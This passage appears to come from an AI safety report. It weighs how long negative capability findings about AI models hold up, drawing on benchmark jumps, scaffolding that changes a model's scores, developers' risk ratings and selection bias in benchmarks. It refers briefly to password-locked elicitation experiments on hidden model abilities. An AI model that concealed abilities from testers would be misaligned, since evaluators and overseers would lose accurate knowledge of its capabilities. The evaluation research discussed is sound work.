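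ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%. Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that the foundation uses to compare models, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On the same day, the model scored 99.9% with software that included memory-management features designed by OpenAI. A tester with only the standard software would have concluded that the model failed more than a third of the test.

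AISI's simulated attack on a company network has 32 steps. The best model at one point completed 16 of them on average, and a later one finished the whole attack in 6 runs out of 10. A simple calculation suggests that averaging half the steps is not far from success. Suppose that every step is equally hard and that the first failure ends the run. A model that succeeds at each step 95.3% of the time then completes 16 steps on average, and one that succeeds 98.4% of the time finishes 6 runs in 10. The calculation is only a guide, because real steps vary in difficulty and a model can get stuck repeatedly at the same one, but it shows that a small gain in reliability can turn a model that usually fails a long task into one that usually finishes it.

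OpenAI's ratings of its own models changed almost as quickly. In February 2026 the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cyber capability, as a precaution. On 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level. Less than four weeks earlier, it had said only that it could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

All of these changes came from newer models. Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3, may still do badly on it. A safety case that covers only one model doesn't become false when a competitor releases a better one. The record is therefore better evidence of how soon a developer will need a new argument for its next model than of whether the old argument was wrong.

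A changed result from the same model is more direct evidence against inability arguments. The clearest case is still GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 5% to 71% with new scaffolding, which Barnett and Thiergart cite. Greenblatt and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers knew of only a few natural examples of tests missing an ability that a model had. That may be partly because few people have much reason to retest an old model with new tools.

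### Negative findings that still stood in autumn 2026

Other negative findings have lasted. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had also not found that its models doubled the speed of AI research. It does not appear to have announced a change to either finding by early October.

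The finding about novel weapons is hard to support with the methods that worked best in the password experiments, because those methods require good demonstrations of the task and nobody can demonstrate a weapon that doesn't exist yet. Testers can use known weapons instead, but a model's performance on those may be a poor predictor of what it could invent. Anthropic's statement about well-resourced actors also suggests that the model may not be far below the threshold, and small testing errors matter most near the threshold.

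The finding about research speed has better evidence in one respect, because Anthropic would probably notice a doubling. It uses its models for its own research every day and has a strong incentive to get as much out of them as it can. Smaller changes are hard to measure because nobody can observe how fast the same research would have gone without AI. On 30 November the company published the quantum algorithm for lattice problems that its models had found. That is striking original research, but a single result in cryptography doesn't show how fast AI research as a whole is moving.

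The result of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues also still holds for models from mid-2025. There was less evidence about newer models. In November 2026, Reflection said its own laboratory trials of more capable models were at an early stage.

### Why unsolved benchmarks exaggerate the rate of failure

The rapid rise of benchmark scores is a poor guide to how long negative findings normally last. People who design benchmarks choose problems that current models fail, because a test that every model passes is useless for comparing them. They also avoid problems so difficult that every model would score zero for years. The remaining tasks are just beyond what current models can do, and better models are likely to solve these first.

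Suppose current models fail at 100 tasks and newer ones will solve 20 of them within a year. If designers build a benchmark for each of 15 of those 20 tasks but for only 5 of the other 80, models will solve three-quarters of the benchmarks within a year but only a fifth of the tasks.

Benchmarks also tend to use problems that a computer can mark, which makes them unusually easy to train for. As the password experiments showed, a developer who can recognise correct answers can improve a model without any demonstrations. Growing cells or planning an attack on a defended company gives much slower and less reliable feedback. News coverage adds another bias, because a benchmark that goes from "unsolvable" to solved in a few months makes a better story than one whose scores have barely changed.

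OpenAI's cyber rating is less open to this objection because the company chose the threshold for the danger it represents, whether or not models could already reach it. But it is only one case, and it attracted attention because the rating changed. Bernstein avoided this selection problem with NIST's ciphers by counting all 69 submissions, including those nobody had broken. A comparable count for AI would list every negative safety finding that developers published in a given year and check each one later, both with newer models and with the same model and better tools. Without such a list, nobody can calculate a reliable hazard rate for these findings.
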